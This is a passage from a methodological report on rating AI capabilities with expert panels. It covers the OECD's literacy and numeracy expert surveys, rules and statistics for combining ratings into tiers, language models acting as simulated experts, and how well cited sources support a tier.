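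### One system or one for each question

Most of the disagreement about numeracy arose because experts read the task in two ways. One of the disputed questions shows a saleswoman's logbook of work trips and asks for the travel expenses she can claim for the latest one. This only requires multiplying the miles by the rate per mile and adding a fixed daily sum. Some experts reasoned that a team could train a system on many similar tables until it got such questions right, and they rated AI highly. Others thought of a single system that would have to answer this question and also read the maps, count the objects in the photographs and interpret the graphs. They doubted that anyone could build it with current techniques, so they gave the logbook question a low rating too.

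The OECD had told the experts to imagine one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions. Some experts still treated each question as a separate problem, as much AI research did at the time, when a team would choose a narrow task, collect data for it and train a system. The many question formats in the numeracy test encouraged this approach.

As a result, the experts split into two camps. Of the 15 who eventually rated numeracy, five gave AI average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four gave average ratings between 80% and 100%. (The OECD's counts of the camps vary slightly from chapter to chapter.) The published figure of two thirds lies between these positions and does not represent either camp.

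One expert's ratings fell because he interpreted the question differently, not because he thought AI had become less capable. Vasile Rus, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, gave AI an average of 70% on numeracy in 2016 and 2% in 2021. He explained that in 2021 he had assumed a much more general system. His literacy rating fell for the same reason, while most of his colleagues' ratings rose.

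Literacy had a milder version of the same problem. Some experts thought "shallow" processing would be enough for certain questions, since a system could find the passage whose wording was closest to the question. Others wanted the system to interpret the meaning, because it would need to do so for similar questions outside the test. The panel also split evenly on several questions that included graphs.

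When the experts compared the systems they had imagined, much of the disagreement disappeared. An optimist described a program that would recognise the type of each question and pass it to a specialised system. He was confident it would work on the test, but it would be likely to fail if the questions changed slightly. Some pessimists had in mind one system trained on text and images together, which was still at an early stage. The optimists and pessimists could accept each other's technical claims, because their ratings of 90% and 10% referred to different kinds of system.

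### How the OECD revised the question

The experts proposed several changes, and the OECD tried them with the four specialists in September 2022. It gave them a description of what the numeracy test measures and nine sample questions of varying difficulty. Before rating anything, each specialist had to describe one system that could tackle the whole test. Experts had also called the budget of USD 1 million unrealistic, so the OECD replaced it with an effort the size of a major commercial AI project.

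Some questions require the person to click on part of the screen, which was awkward for software and had nothing to do with numeracy. The new instructions also allowed the imagined developers to convert these questions into a form the system could handle. A question that asks people to count packaged bottles in a picture was a harder case. The experts in 2016 gave it the lowest rating of all, because the packaging hid many of the bottles from the computer vision of the time. A "No" on this question was therefore weak evidence about whether AI could count. People who take the test are assumed to have ordinary eyesight, and a rater judging numeracy alone has to know whether to assume the same of AI.

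The OECD had already changed the answer scale. In 2016, some experts used "Maybe" to mean that they didn't know, and others used it to mean a hesitant yes. The 2021 survey asked how confident they were that AI could carry out the task, with answers of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or "Don't know". This scale is better but still ambiguous, because an expert who chooses 75% may be fairly sure that the system would always get the question right, or quite certain that it would get it right three times out of four.

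With the revised instructions, all four specialists understood that they were rating one system for the whole test. They also held nearly the same view of the technology and where it was heading, but their ratings still differed, this time because they treated expected progress differently. Research on mathematical reasoning had sped up in the months before, with new tests and several language models adapted for quantitative problems. Three of the specialists gave middling to high ratings because they expected a development project to succeed in less than a year. The fourth gave low ratings because existing techniques could not yet produce such a system, though he too thought that AI would probably get there within a year.

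The OECD concluded that the one-year preparation period, which had seemed harmless in 2016, needed to be shorter. When a field moves quickly, a period that long makes "current" mean anything from today to twelve months from now.

It is unclear how much the rewording reduced disagreement among the experts. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023), the standard deviation of the experts' average numeracy ratings fell from 35.1 points in 2021 to 24.0 in 2022. But the 2022 group was small, consisted entirely of specialists and had nine more months of research to draw on, any of which could have narrowed the spread.

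For the occupational tests, experts judged whether AI and robots could do practical tasks from fields such as nursing and product design. The OECD changed the instructions again, letting experts assume any amount of development effort as long as the techniques were established. This removed the arguments about budgets, but it also meant that experts could rate a task as possible even if it would be absurdly expensive to achieve. The tasks also required knowledge of robotics that many AI researchers lack. The ratings again varied considerably.

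### Discussion without new ratings

In a Delphi study, experts answer again after seeing what others think. In the 2021 study, each expert received a sheet showing their own rating of every question next to the group's average, and the meeting focused on the questions with the most disagreement. The OECD then reopened the survey so that experts could revise their ratings. None of the 11 changed any, and the OECD stopped offering the option in later studies.

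Baret and colleagues report that experts often said during the meeting how they would change their ratings now that they understood the task better. Having said so, they apparently saw little reason to go back through a survey of 113 questions. The published percentages are therefore the ratings from before the discussion. Statistically, the study was a one-off survey followed by a meeting, and anything the experts learned from one another appears only in the OECD's written account.

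Kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was generally low across the experiments. It was calculated from answers that some of the experts no longer held, which helps to explain the low values.

A shorter second survey might have worked better. By the OECD's final count, 9 literacy and 38 numeracy questions lacked two-thirds agreement. Asking for new ratings of only those 47 would have more than halved the work. A short meeting before the first survey about what the task meant would also have revealed the disagreement over whether to consider one system or many before it affected the data.

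### Finding the experts, and how many to ask

The OECD chose its core group largely by recommendation. Social scientists who study AI and the economy suggested some of the computer scientists, who then suggested others. This method finds qualified people quickly, but they are likely to know one another and read the same papers.

The OECD wanted a much larger group for the science test, which used questions from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. The team identified 170 experienced researchers in 19 countries, 119 of them recommended by the core group, and also approached 19 graduate students.

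| | Approached | Replied to first email | Completed survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the core group | 119 | 34 | 13 |
| Found by the OECD team | 51 | 10 | 5 |
| Graduate students | 19 | 19 | 15 |
| Total | 189 | 63 | 33 |

Only 18 of the 170 experienced researchers, about 11%, completed the survey, and nearly half of the final group were students. Most of those who dropped out cited a lack of time or interest. Researchers in industry were often uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy. The people who know the newest systems best may therefore have been among the hardest to recruit.

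The OECD also tested what would persuade people to complete the survey. It divided the 44 experienced researchers who had replied into four random groups of 11 and offered them EUR 800, co-authorship of a future report, both, or nothing. More than half of the group offered only money completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. The group offered both had the highest completion rate. Each person accounts for nine percentage points in groups this small, so the exact rates are unreliable, but money clearly looks more effective than co-authorship. The experts said their main reason for taking part was interest in the test questions. The students each received EUR 250.

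Did the larger group give better answers? The table shows the average confidence that AI could solve the science questions.

| Difficulty | 12 core experts | 33 newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 73% |
| Medium | 62% | 53% |
| Hard | 56% | 45% |

The OECD regards these results as similar and decided to rely on small groups of familiar experts in future. The newcomers were less confident at every level, though, and the gap grew with difficulty. A rough calculation shows how seriously to take it. Individual experts' averages in literacy and science had standard deviations of about 16 points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then

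$$16\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{33}} \approx 5.4$$

points. The gap of 5 points on easy questions could well be chance, while the gap of 11 on hard ones is about two standard errors and might be real. If it is real, the size of the group need not be the cause. The core experts had seen the questions in advance and could discuss them, and they were all established researchers.

The better argument for small groups is that extra experts add little. Going from 12 experts to 33 reduces the standard error of the average from 4.6 points to 2.8, but it does not reduce an error that everyone shares. If half the group reads the question one way and half another, a larger group only measures the split more precisely. It is also unclear whether the result for science would carry over to numeracy, because the science questions were mostly text, which AI researchers knew how to judge.

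### Checking the ratings against real systems

For science, the OECD could compare the experts' ratings with a direct measure of AI performance. Researchers tested GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on 16 of the questions the experts had rated. The model, which had come out shortly before the experts gave their ratings, solved 12 of the 16, including all the easy ones.

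The experts' average confidence was above 50% for 11 of the 12 questions that GPT-3.5 solved, and below 50% for two of the four it failed. By that threshold, they were right about 13 of the 16 questions. This evidence is too weak to support the OECD's conclusion that experts can correctly assess the state of the art, since answering yes to every question would have been right 12 times. The experts' three misses were close, though, with average ratings of 47%, 55% and 62%.

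The comparison is also slightly unfair to the experts. They had rated an imaginary system adapted to the science test, whereas GPT-3.5 was a general model that nobody had adapted. A purpose-built system might still have answered the questions that the experts considered solvable and GPT-3.5 failed. Asking about an imaginary system let the experts give ratings before a real one existed, but it also made those ratings hard to check later.

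In 2021 the 11 experts rated every question on the adult tests a second time, for the AI of 2026, and the majority expected AI to solve all of them, in both literacy and numeracy. The four specialists, who gave a single answer for the whole numeracy test, expected the same. Three members of the 2016 panel had made more cautious forecasts for 2026. They expected AI to solve 80% of the hardest literacy questions but only 40% of the hardest numeracy questions.

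A result of 100% under the OECD's method means only that more experts said yes than no on each question, with a confidence of 75% counted as a yes. If every expert had been 75% confident about each of the 57 literacy questions, and that confidence had been well calibrated, AI would be expected to solve about 43 of them, but the result would still have been 100%.

As of early October 2026, the OECD does not appear to have published results for any AI system on the adult tests, so the forecast is still unconfirmed as its deadline arrives. Indirect evidence supports it, more clearly for literacy. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension Question Difficulty* (2025) found that language models answered reading questions more accurately than the human participants. But those participants got between 82% and 90% right, depending on the type of question,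 whereas the average adult gets half of the OECD's literacy questions right. The OECD's test is harder, so the study does not show that AI can solve every question on it.

The gold-medal performances at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad leave little doubt that AI can do the calculations in the adult numeracy test. But the test depends at least as much on reading charts or counting objects in pictures, which the Olympiad does not measure, so a system that won a medal could still get those questions wrong.

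Running a current model once on 113 questions would settle the forecast. The OECD has already done similar work for *Putting AI to the test*, in which GPT models answered PISA questions in reading, mathematics and science and their results were compared with those of 15-year-olds. In 2021, experts had to guess what a team could build for the numeracy test in a year. General-purpose models have removed much of the need for this imaginary project, because anyone with the questions can now give them to an existing model.

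### What a question to an expert must specify

Some capabilities still have no usable test, and there the wording of the question matters as much as the choice of expert. Here is how the OECD's numeracy question might read with the known gaps closed:

> Consider one AI system that has to answer all the questions in a numeracy test. It uses only techniques published before 1 March 2026. Its developers have three months and USD 5 million to adapt it. They see nine sample questions but not the test itself. The system receives text and images as a person would, but may type its answers instead of clicking. How many of 56 questions like the samples would it answer correctly at the first attempt? Give your best estimate and a range that you are 80% sure contains the true number. Name the systems or test results you base your answer on.

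The dates and sums here are only illustrations, but two experts who agree about the technology should have no reason to give different numbers. "One AI system" and "all the questions" rule out a separate solution for each question. The cut-off date and the three months fix when the capability has to exist. Hiding the test from the developers prevents them from building a system that works only on those 56 questions.

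Asking experts for a number of correct answers removes the ambiguity of "Maybe", and somebody can later check the estimate by running a system under the same conditions. The range records the expert's uncertainty separately from the estimate. But an expert who gives only a total doesn't reveal which kinds of question are hard for AI. The organiser could ask for separate totals for text, tables and images, which would still be far less work than rating 56 questions one by one.

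Asking experts for their sources may be the most useful part of the questioning. If one expert cites a recent test result that another hasn't heard of, their disagreement comes from having different information, and sharing the reference may resolve it. If both cite the same result but give different numbers, they disagree about what it means, which is worth an hour's discussion.

No wording will anticipate everything, and Baret and colleagues point out that experts will read only so much preparatory material when the rating itself is already long. Testing the question on two or three people and asking them to describe the system they have in mind would be a quick way to find the remaining gaps.

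### From ratings to direct measures

The OECD found that its experts disagreed in their numerical ratings but, in discussion, usually agreed on what AI could do and where it struggled. On numeracy, both camps in 2021 accepted that a collection of narrow systems could handle the test and that an AI with general mathematical ability was still out of reach. Even after several rounds of improved instructions, the ratings did not reflect this agreement.

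Even a small panel of experts also took more time and money than the OECD had expected, which was a problem because it wanted to update its measures every few years. The experts kept citing benchmarks and competitions to justify their ratings, so the OECD shifted its effort towards collecting and combining those results directly. Experts now had to choose the relevant tests and interpret the scores, and they helped to build the capability scales on which the OECD later placed AI.

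That is a better use of their knowledge, because the experiments suggest that experts know the published evidence better than they can predict a score on an unfamiliar test. Using ratings to fill the gaps between tests is also difficult, because the ratings were least dependable where researchers had done little work, and those areas are the most likely to lack direct measures. The experts found literacy easier to rate than numeracy, for example, because language research already had benchmarks with similar questions. The OECD still intends to consult experts in the less studied areas, on tasks that nobody has had a commercial reason to automate or that are plainly beyond current systems. For such tasks, a written explanation of what AI still cannot do may be more useful than a percentage.

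## Combining experts' ratings into one tier

A table lists one tier per capability, but experts rarely agree on which tier that should be. Suppose seven experts rate the same capability on a five-tier scale and answer 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4. The mean and median are both 3, so using either would place the capability in tier 3, which only one of the seven experts chose.

### Averages, majorities and thresholds

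Taking the mean treats the tiers as evenly spaced. If the tiers are numbered 1, 2, 3, 10, 20, as in the first section, the mean of these ratings is 5.6, which falls between tiers 3 and 4. The median is still tier 3, because it depends only on the tiers' order.

The threshold method also uses only the order of the tiers. For each tier, the organiser counts the experts who put the capability at that tier or higher. The capability gets the highest tier for which the count is large enough.

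| Is it at least this tier? | Experts who say yes | Simple majority | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 | 7 of 7 | Pass | Pass |
| Tier 3 | 4 of 7 | Pass | Fail |
| Tier 4 | 3 of 7 | Fail | Fail |
| Tier 5 | 0 of 7 | Fail | Fail |

A simple majority gives tier 3 and a two-thirds rule gives tier 2. With an odd number of experts, the simple majority always gives the median, and here that depends entirely on the expert in the middle. If she changed her 3 to a 2 or a 4, the simple majority result would change to the same tier. The mean would move by only a seventh of a tier, and the two-thirds rule would still give tier 2.

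The organiser has to choose the rule before seeing the ratings. Once the ratings are known, a developer hoping to avoid extra safety measures could argue for a two-thirds rule, which gives tier 2. Its marketing department could defend tier 3 as the majority view. A regulator who wanted strict controls could argue that three of the seven experts are enough, which gives tier 4. All three rules are defensible, so readers couldn't tell that somebody had picked one for its result.

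The rule has to cover abstentions too. Suppose one of the experts who chose tier 2 answers "don't know" instead. Four of the remaining six, exactly two thirds, choose tier 3 or higher, so the capability moves up a tier. If the organiser includes the abstainer in the total, the count is still four of seven and the capability stays in tier 2.

### Averaging probabilities

Experts can also give a probability for each tier instead of naming one. Suppose the three low raters each give 80% to tier 2 and 20% to tier 3, the three high raters each give 80% to tier 4 and 20% to tier 3, and the expert in the middle gives 60% to tier 3 and 20% each to tiers 2 and 4. The average of all seven is 37% for tier 2, 26% for tier 3 and 37% for tier 4. Tier 3 is the least likely of the three, which the mean and median of the original ratings could not show.

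*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a more extreme example. One expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the quantity to be. Averaging their probabilities instead keeps both ranges.

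Researchers compared averaging experts' middle estimates with averaging their probabilities on 49 studies, in which 530 experts estimated 580 quantities with known or later established values. Averaging the middle estimates typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as averaging the probabilities. In a recent study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, but the median of their averaged probabilities was close to 200.

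Those were open-ended quantities, where one extreme guess can distort an average. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that a few expert errors are so large that averaging may never settle on a stable value. On a five-tier scale, an expert can be wrong by at most four tiers. But the problem returns if the organiser asks for a number and converts it into a tier afterwards. If seven experts say that a system can complete tasks lasting 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2,000 hours, the mean is 288 hours and the median is 3.

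### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement on an ordered scale is the interquartile range, the distance between the ratings a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. The seven experts' ratings have an interquartile range of two tiers, from 2 to 4. Ratings of 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 have the same interquartile range, even though they spread over the whole scale and the seven experts' ratings form two groups.

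Weighted kappa compares two experts who have rated the same set of capabilities:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of capabilities that one expert puts in tier $i$ and the other in tier $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected if both had rated at random. The penalty $w_{ij}$ grows with the distance between the tiers. With the common choice $(i-j)^2$, ratings of 2 and 4 get four times the penalty of ratings of 2 and 3, whereas ordinary kappa gives both pairs the same penalty.

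Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of experts and tolerates missing ratings:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same capability, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the table. With only one capability, $D_o$ and $D_e$ are equal and alpha is 0, so suppose the seven experts also rate two other capabilities.

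| Capability | Ratings | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 1.00 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.24 |
| C | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.24 |

When every capability has the same number of ratings, $D_o/D_e$ equals the average variance within a row divided by the variance of all the ratings together. The average within rows is 0.492 and the variance of all 21 ratings is 2.5, so

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.492}{2.5} \approx 0.80$$

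This is good agreement by a common rule of thumb, but the experts are as divided on capability A as before. Alpha is high because B and C are at opposite ends of the scale. Moving all of B's ratings up one tier and all of C's down one would leave the disagreement within each row unchanged but lower alpha to 0.38. A table should therefore report the spread for each row as well as a single alpha. Using squared differences also assumes that the tiers are evenly spaced. Ordinal alpha avoids this assumption by basing the distance between two tiers on the number of ratings that lie between them.

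High agreement can also reflect shared sources, such as the benchmarks that the OECD's experts relied on. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is $\rho$, then $n$ experts are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, seven experts are worth 1.75. The organiser cannot calculate $\rho$ without knowing the true tiers, but can count how many different pieces of evidence the seven rationales cite.

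### Cooke's classical model

The methods so far count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions (the "seed" questions of the IDEA protocol). The experts don't know the answers to these questions, but the organiser already knows them or will learn them later.

For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below them. These values mark off four bins, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. If $p_k$ are those four percentages and $s_k$ the shares of $N$ true answers that actually fell into each bin, then

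$$T = 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}, \qquad C = P(\chi^2_3 \ge T)$$

The calibration score $C$ is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score:

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_{ik}}$$

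Here $r_{ik}$ is the fraction of the full range for question $i$ that bin $k$ takes up. The full range covers every expert's values and the true answer, plus 10% at each end. Experts who give narrower ranges get a higher $I$. Each expert's weight is proportional to $C \times I$, and experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight.

The table shows three invented experts after ten test questions, with a cut-off of 0.05. The information scores are also invented.

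| Expert | True answers in the four bins | $C$ | $I$ | $C \times I$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 73% |
| Confident | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 27% |
| Very confident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0.005 | 0% |

Calibration affects the weights much more than information does, because the best and worst of these experts differ by a factor of about 300 in calibration and only 3 in information. In a real study, the analyst scores the weighted panel as if it were one more expert and chooses the cut-off that gives the panel the highest $C \times I$.

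Weighting the experts' ratings can change the tier. If the three experts who gave the original capability a 4 together held 70% of the weight, even the two-thirds rule would assign tier 4, rather than the tier 2 it gave with equal weights.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two problems with that comparison. The comparison used $C \times I$ to score the panels, which also determines the weights, and it used the same test questions to set the weights and to evaluate them.

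A fairer check is to set the weights using some of the test questions and score the panel on the others. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that early attempts at this gave mixed results. One found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two later analyses by another team disagreed about whether the difference was significant. For 33 newer studies, Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions and scored the panels on the remaining 20%, averaging over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33. Cooke and colleagues later included more studies and found that performance weights did better in 42 of 49.

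These wins are still measured by $C \times I$, and they came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so the loss in calibration is small, but someone who mainly wants well-calibrated ranges has little reason to prefer performance weights.

Other measures also favour the weights, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of the older studies in which the weighted panel's median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions, but those predictions came from overlapping splits of a few dozen studies. In the comparison by Cooke and colleagues, averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted panel and 1.46 times as large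 as those from equally weighted probabilities. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for probabilities. The weights added about 13%, measured on the same questions that had set them.

Luck is unlikely to explain why some experts did better on the test than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, and the best experts in the shuffled panels did worse than the best in the real ones. The probability of such a result by chance was below one in a million. The benefit of weighting experts unequally was larger when a panel had one outstanding expert. Where the model gave all the weight to one person, the panel's score on held-out questions was typically twice that of equal weights, compared with 1.4 times elsewhere.

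Cooke co-wrote both of these analyses of his own method. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, argued that only experiments could show whether unequal weights are useful. Bolger and Rowe, who later worked with Baret on the OECD's chapter about questioning experts, doubted that anyone could build a valid measure of expertise to base the weights on. They considered ten test questions too few. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), they calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The 33 studies in Colson and Cooke's analysis had between 7 and 17 test questions each.

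*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply in the same journal issue, objected that the critics had ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform. On average, the held-out results published since then support the reply. Ten questions can also expose gross overconfidence, as the third invented expert shows. But Bolger and Rowe are right that ten questions cannot separate two fairly good experts, so a split such as 73% to 27% is more precise than the evidence supports.

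Test questions can also be too similar to one another. The formula for $C$ assumes that they are independent, but if the same unexpected event affects many of the answers, a well-calibrated expert can miss them all at once. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. His baseline estimates for three real social-science studies imply that 18 to 21 test questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent questions.

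### Test questions for AI capabilities

A panel rating AI capabilities needs test questions that resemble the capability it will rate and have answers its members can't look up. Forecasts of benchmark scores three months ahead would qualify, but the organiser would have to wait three months to weight the experts' ratings. By then the experts would be rating systems that did not exist when they took the test, and their knowledge of the older systems might no longer help.

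To avoid the wait, the organiser could run several current systems on new tasks just before the panel meets, keep the scores secret and ask the experts to estimate them. The organiser could also remove one system's score from a published table and ask the experts to estimate it from the rest, though those who follow the field may remember the missing score.

Calleo's warning applies strongly here, because an expert who underestimates a new model will probably be too low on every question about it. Twenty such questions therefore give little more information than one. Questions about several developers' systems and unrelated skills would be better, although unexpectedly fast or slow progress across AI would still affect them all.

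Different weights for experts are hardest to justify for capabilities that have no test, which is where a table most needs experts' judgement. Private tests can show who is good at predicting scores on coding tasks, but that skill may not carry over to capabilities without a test. Equal weights are a reasonable default for those capabilities. The organiser can still use a few test questions to find experts whose ranges are far too narrow and discuss this with them before they rate anything.

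### Language models as panel members

Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered human specialists the most valid source of risk estimates but noted that they are scarce. Language models that simulate experts are cheap and always available.

The most thorough test is in *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which formed each panel by having one model play five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, with the same written evidence. In one experiment, each panel estimated an AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the other agents' results. The experiment used three benchmarks, two of them released after the training cutoffs of the main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The estimates correlated with the true success rates at between 0.91 and 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage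 points. Using the other agents' average as the estimate would have given errors of 12 to 20 points.

These results are good, but when Lorenz and Fritz masked the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks. The panels had therefore relied on what they knew about named systems, and nobody has that knowledge when rating a hypothetical capability for a tier table. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the agents in the evidence, which is also the situation when a new system might reach a higher tier.

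Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study in which human experts estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with help from increasingly capable AI systems. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5.0 points on average, while that panel's differed from a second human panel's by 16.6. This is only limited support, because GPT-5.1's estimates must then differ from the second panel's by at least 11.6 points, and nobody knows which panel was right.

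The simulated experts were also much too alike. In another study, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, and by only 0.5 after they had seen a summary of one another's views. The same role on different models still differed by 4.4 points after the summary. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 virtual experts in 40 roles, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Lorenz and Fritz's evidence suggests that five different models would provide more variety than 50 experts played by one model. In the benchmark experiment, the simulated experts' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

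Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They surveyed six professionals from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, about how they used AI. Six language models then answered as those six people, ten times each. The models' answers were consistent, but they clustered in the middle of the scales, varied less than the professionals' answers and often didn't match them. The sample was small, and several of the models were small or already old. The task was also harder in one respect, because the questions asked about the respondents' own workplaces, which no model could know. But both studies found too little variety in the models' answers. A panel of models rating the original capability might well give seven 3s and hide the disagreement.

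Performance weights may suit models better than people, because it is practical to have a model answer 1,546 test questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), Cooke's weights gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness. They helped most when the panel included unreliable models, but simple averages did about as well when all the models were strong.

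For now, models seem most useful for preparing and processing a human panel's work. In another part of Lorenz and Fritz's study, four of the five simulated experts on each panel misread a question about ransom payments. Their written reasoning revealed an ambiguity that the researchers could remove. Giarimpampa and colleagues also recommend using models to test surveys but not to replace experts.

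*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for rating governments' crisis measures in which experts would argue each case in words and a separate scorer, possibly a language model, would convert all the arguments into ratings. This would remove differences in how strictly people use the scale, leaving differences of judgement. The paper adds that anyone who wants models to do the rating itself must first check them against experts.

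### When to publish two tiers

Baret and colleagues accept that a panel may need two or three estimates if it contains distinct schools of thought. The organiser can also set a rule for this in advance, such as showing two tiers in the table if they are at least two steps apart and each has at least a third of the ratings. The seven experts meet this condition, with three ratings each for tiers 2 and 4. A panel with a single dissenter would not meet it, nor would one whose seven ratings were scattered evenly over the scale.

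Two tiers in one row make sense only if the experts still disagree once the organiser has ruled out the causes described in the previous section, which are different information and different readings of the question. If the experts turn out to have rated two different capabilities, each capability needs its own row and descriptor.

The entry might then read: "Three experts chose tier 2 because they discount the main test, whose questions resemble published examples. Three chose tier 4 because they accept the test, since the system also solved reworded versions of the questions. One chose tier 3." An official who reads this can see that a test with entirely new questions could settle the dispute, but could not learn that from a rating of tier 3 alone.

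## What a cited source can support

In the divided panel of seven, the experts who chose tier 2 and those who chose tier 4 had read the same test but disagreed about whether it measured the capability. A source must meet that condition and others before it supports a tier.

### Four links from source to tier

A citation supports a tier if all of these statements are true:

1. The source contains the result that the entry attributes to it.
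2. The result measures the capability.
3. The result holds for the system version and conditions that the entry names.
4. The capability, measured in this way, meets the tier descriptor.

The fictitious boiler row in the first section shows how each link can fail. The row cites a test report in which Model K named the fault in 83 of 100 cases, and its tier 3 descriptor requires 80% accuracy on boilers that display no error code.

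The original source may not contain the cited result. For example, the institute might have written that 83 of the answers were "plausible", and a newspaper might have reported this as 83 correct diagnoses. A rater who cites the newspaper without reading the institute's report will miss the error.

A correctly quoted score may measure something other than the capability. If the photographs came from a repair forum in Model K's training data, the 83% partly measures memory. A score can also understate the capability. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues explain in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) that test makers can make a test look harder by combining several easy questions into one. A system that gets each of ten easy sums right 95% of the time gets all ten right only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the time. Zhou and colleagues also found that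 a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning made considerable demands on almost every other ability they examined.

The result may not carry over to the system and conditions in the entry. Householders will use whichever release is current, probably with web search on, whereas the institute tested release 2.1 with it off. A result may also not carry over if the test itself changes. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven systems on two versions of the task horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete half the time. Costa estimates that a system with twice another's horizon on the old version had about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. In a table that mixes the two versions, differences between systems would come partly from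 the test.

Finally, a sound result may not match what the tier descriptor covers. Suppose 40 of the 100 boilers displayed an error code, and Model K got all 40 right. It would then have solved only 43 of the 60 cases that the descriptor covers, or 72%, which is too low for tier 3.

Small doubts about the links add up. A reader who is 90% sure of each of the four links, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 66% sure that all four hold. If a link fails, the tier may still be right, but it needs support from another source.

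### What each kind of source can establish

The table ranks six kinds of source by how much they can establish about what AI does in practice.

| Source | What it can establish | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial | Whether people do better with the AI than without it | Slow and expensive, so samples are small and the systems soon out of date |
| Independent test | How a named system performed, according to someone with no stake in the result | Testers may not bring out the system's best performance |
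| Developer's own test | The same, including for unreleased systems | The developer chooses what to publish |
| Expert statement | What an informed person believes, and why | Often relies on tests that the table already cites |
| Extrapolation | Where a trend leads if it continues | Past data cannot show that it will continue |
| Argument from physical or theoretical limits | That something is impossible, or that no known limit forbids it | No bearing on what anyone has built |

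The order assumes that each source is a good example of its kind. An independent test on 5,000 well-chosen questions is better evidence than a trial with 12 participants. The order also depends on the descriptor. If the descriptor concerns what a system does alone, an independent test is more useful than a trial, because a trial's result also depends on how well the participants use the system.

A developer testing its own model has a reason to overstate capabilities that customers would pay for and to understate those that would require it to add safety measures. Its report of a dangerous capability is therefore more believable than a report that it found none.

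### Citations for hypothetical capabilities

When there is no system to test, the only sources are expert statements, extrapolations and arguments about limits, each of which supports less than a reader may assume.

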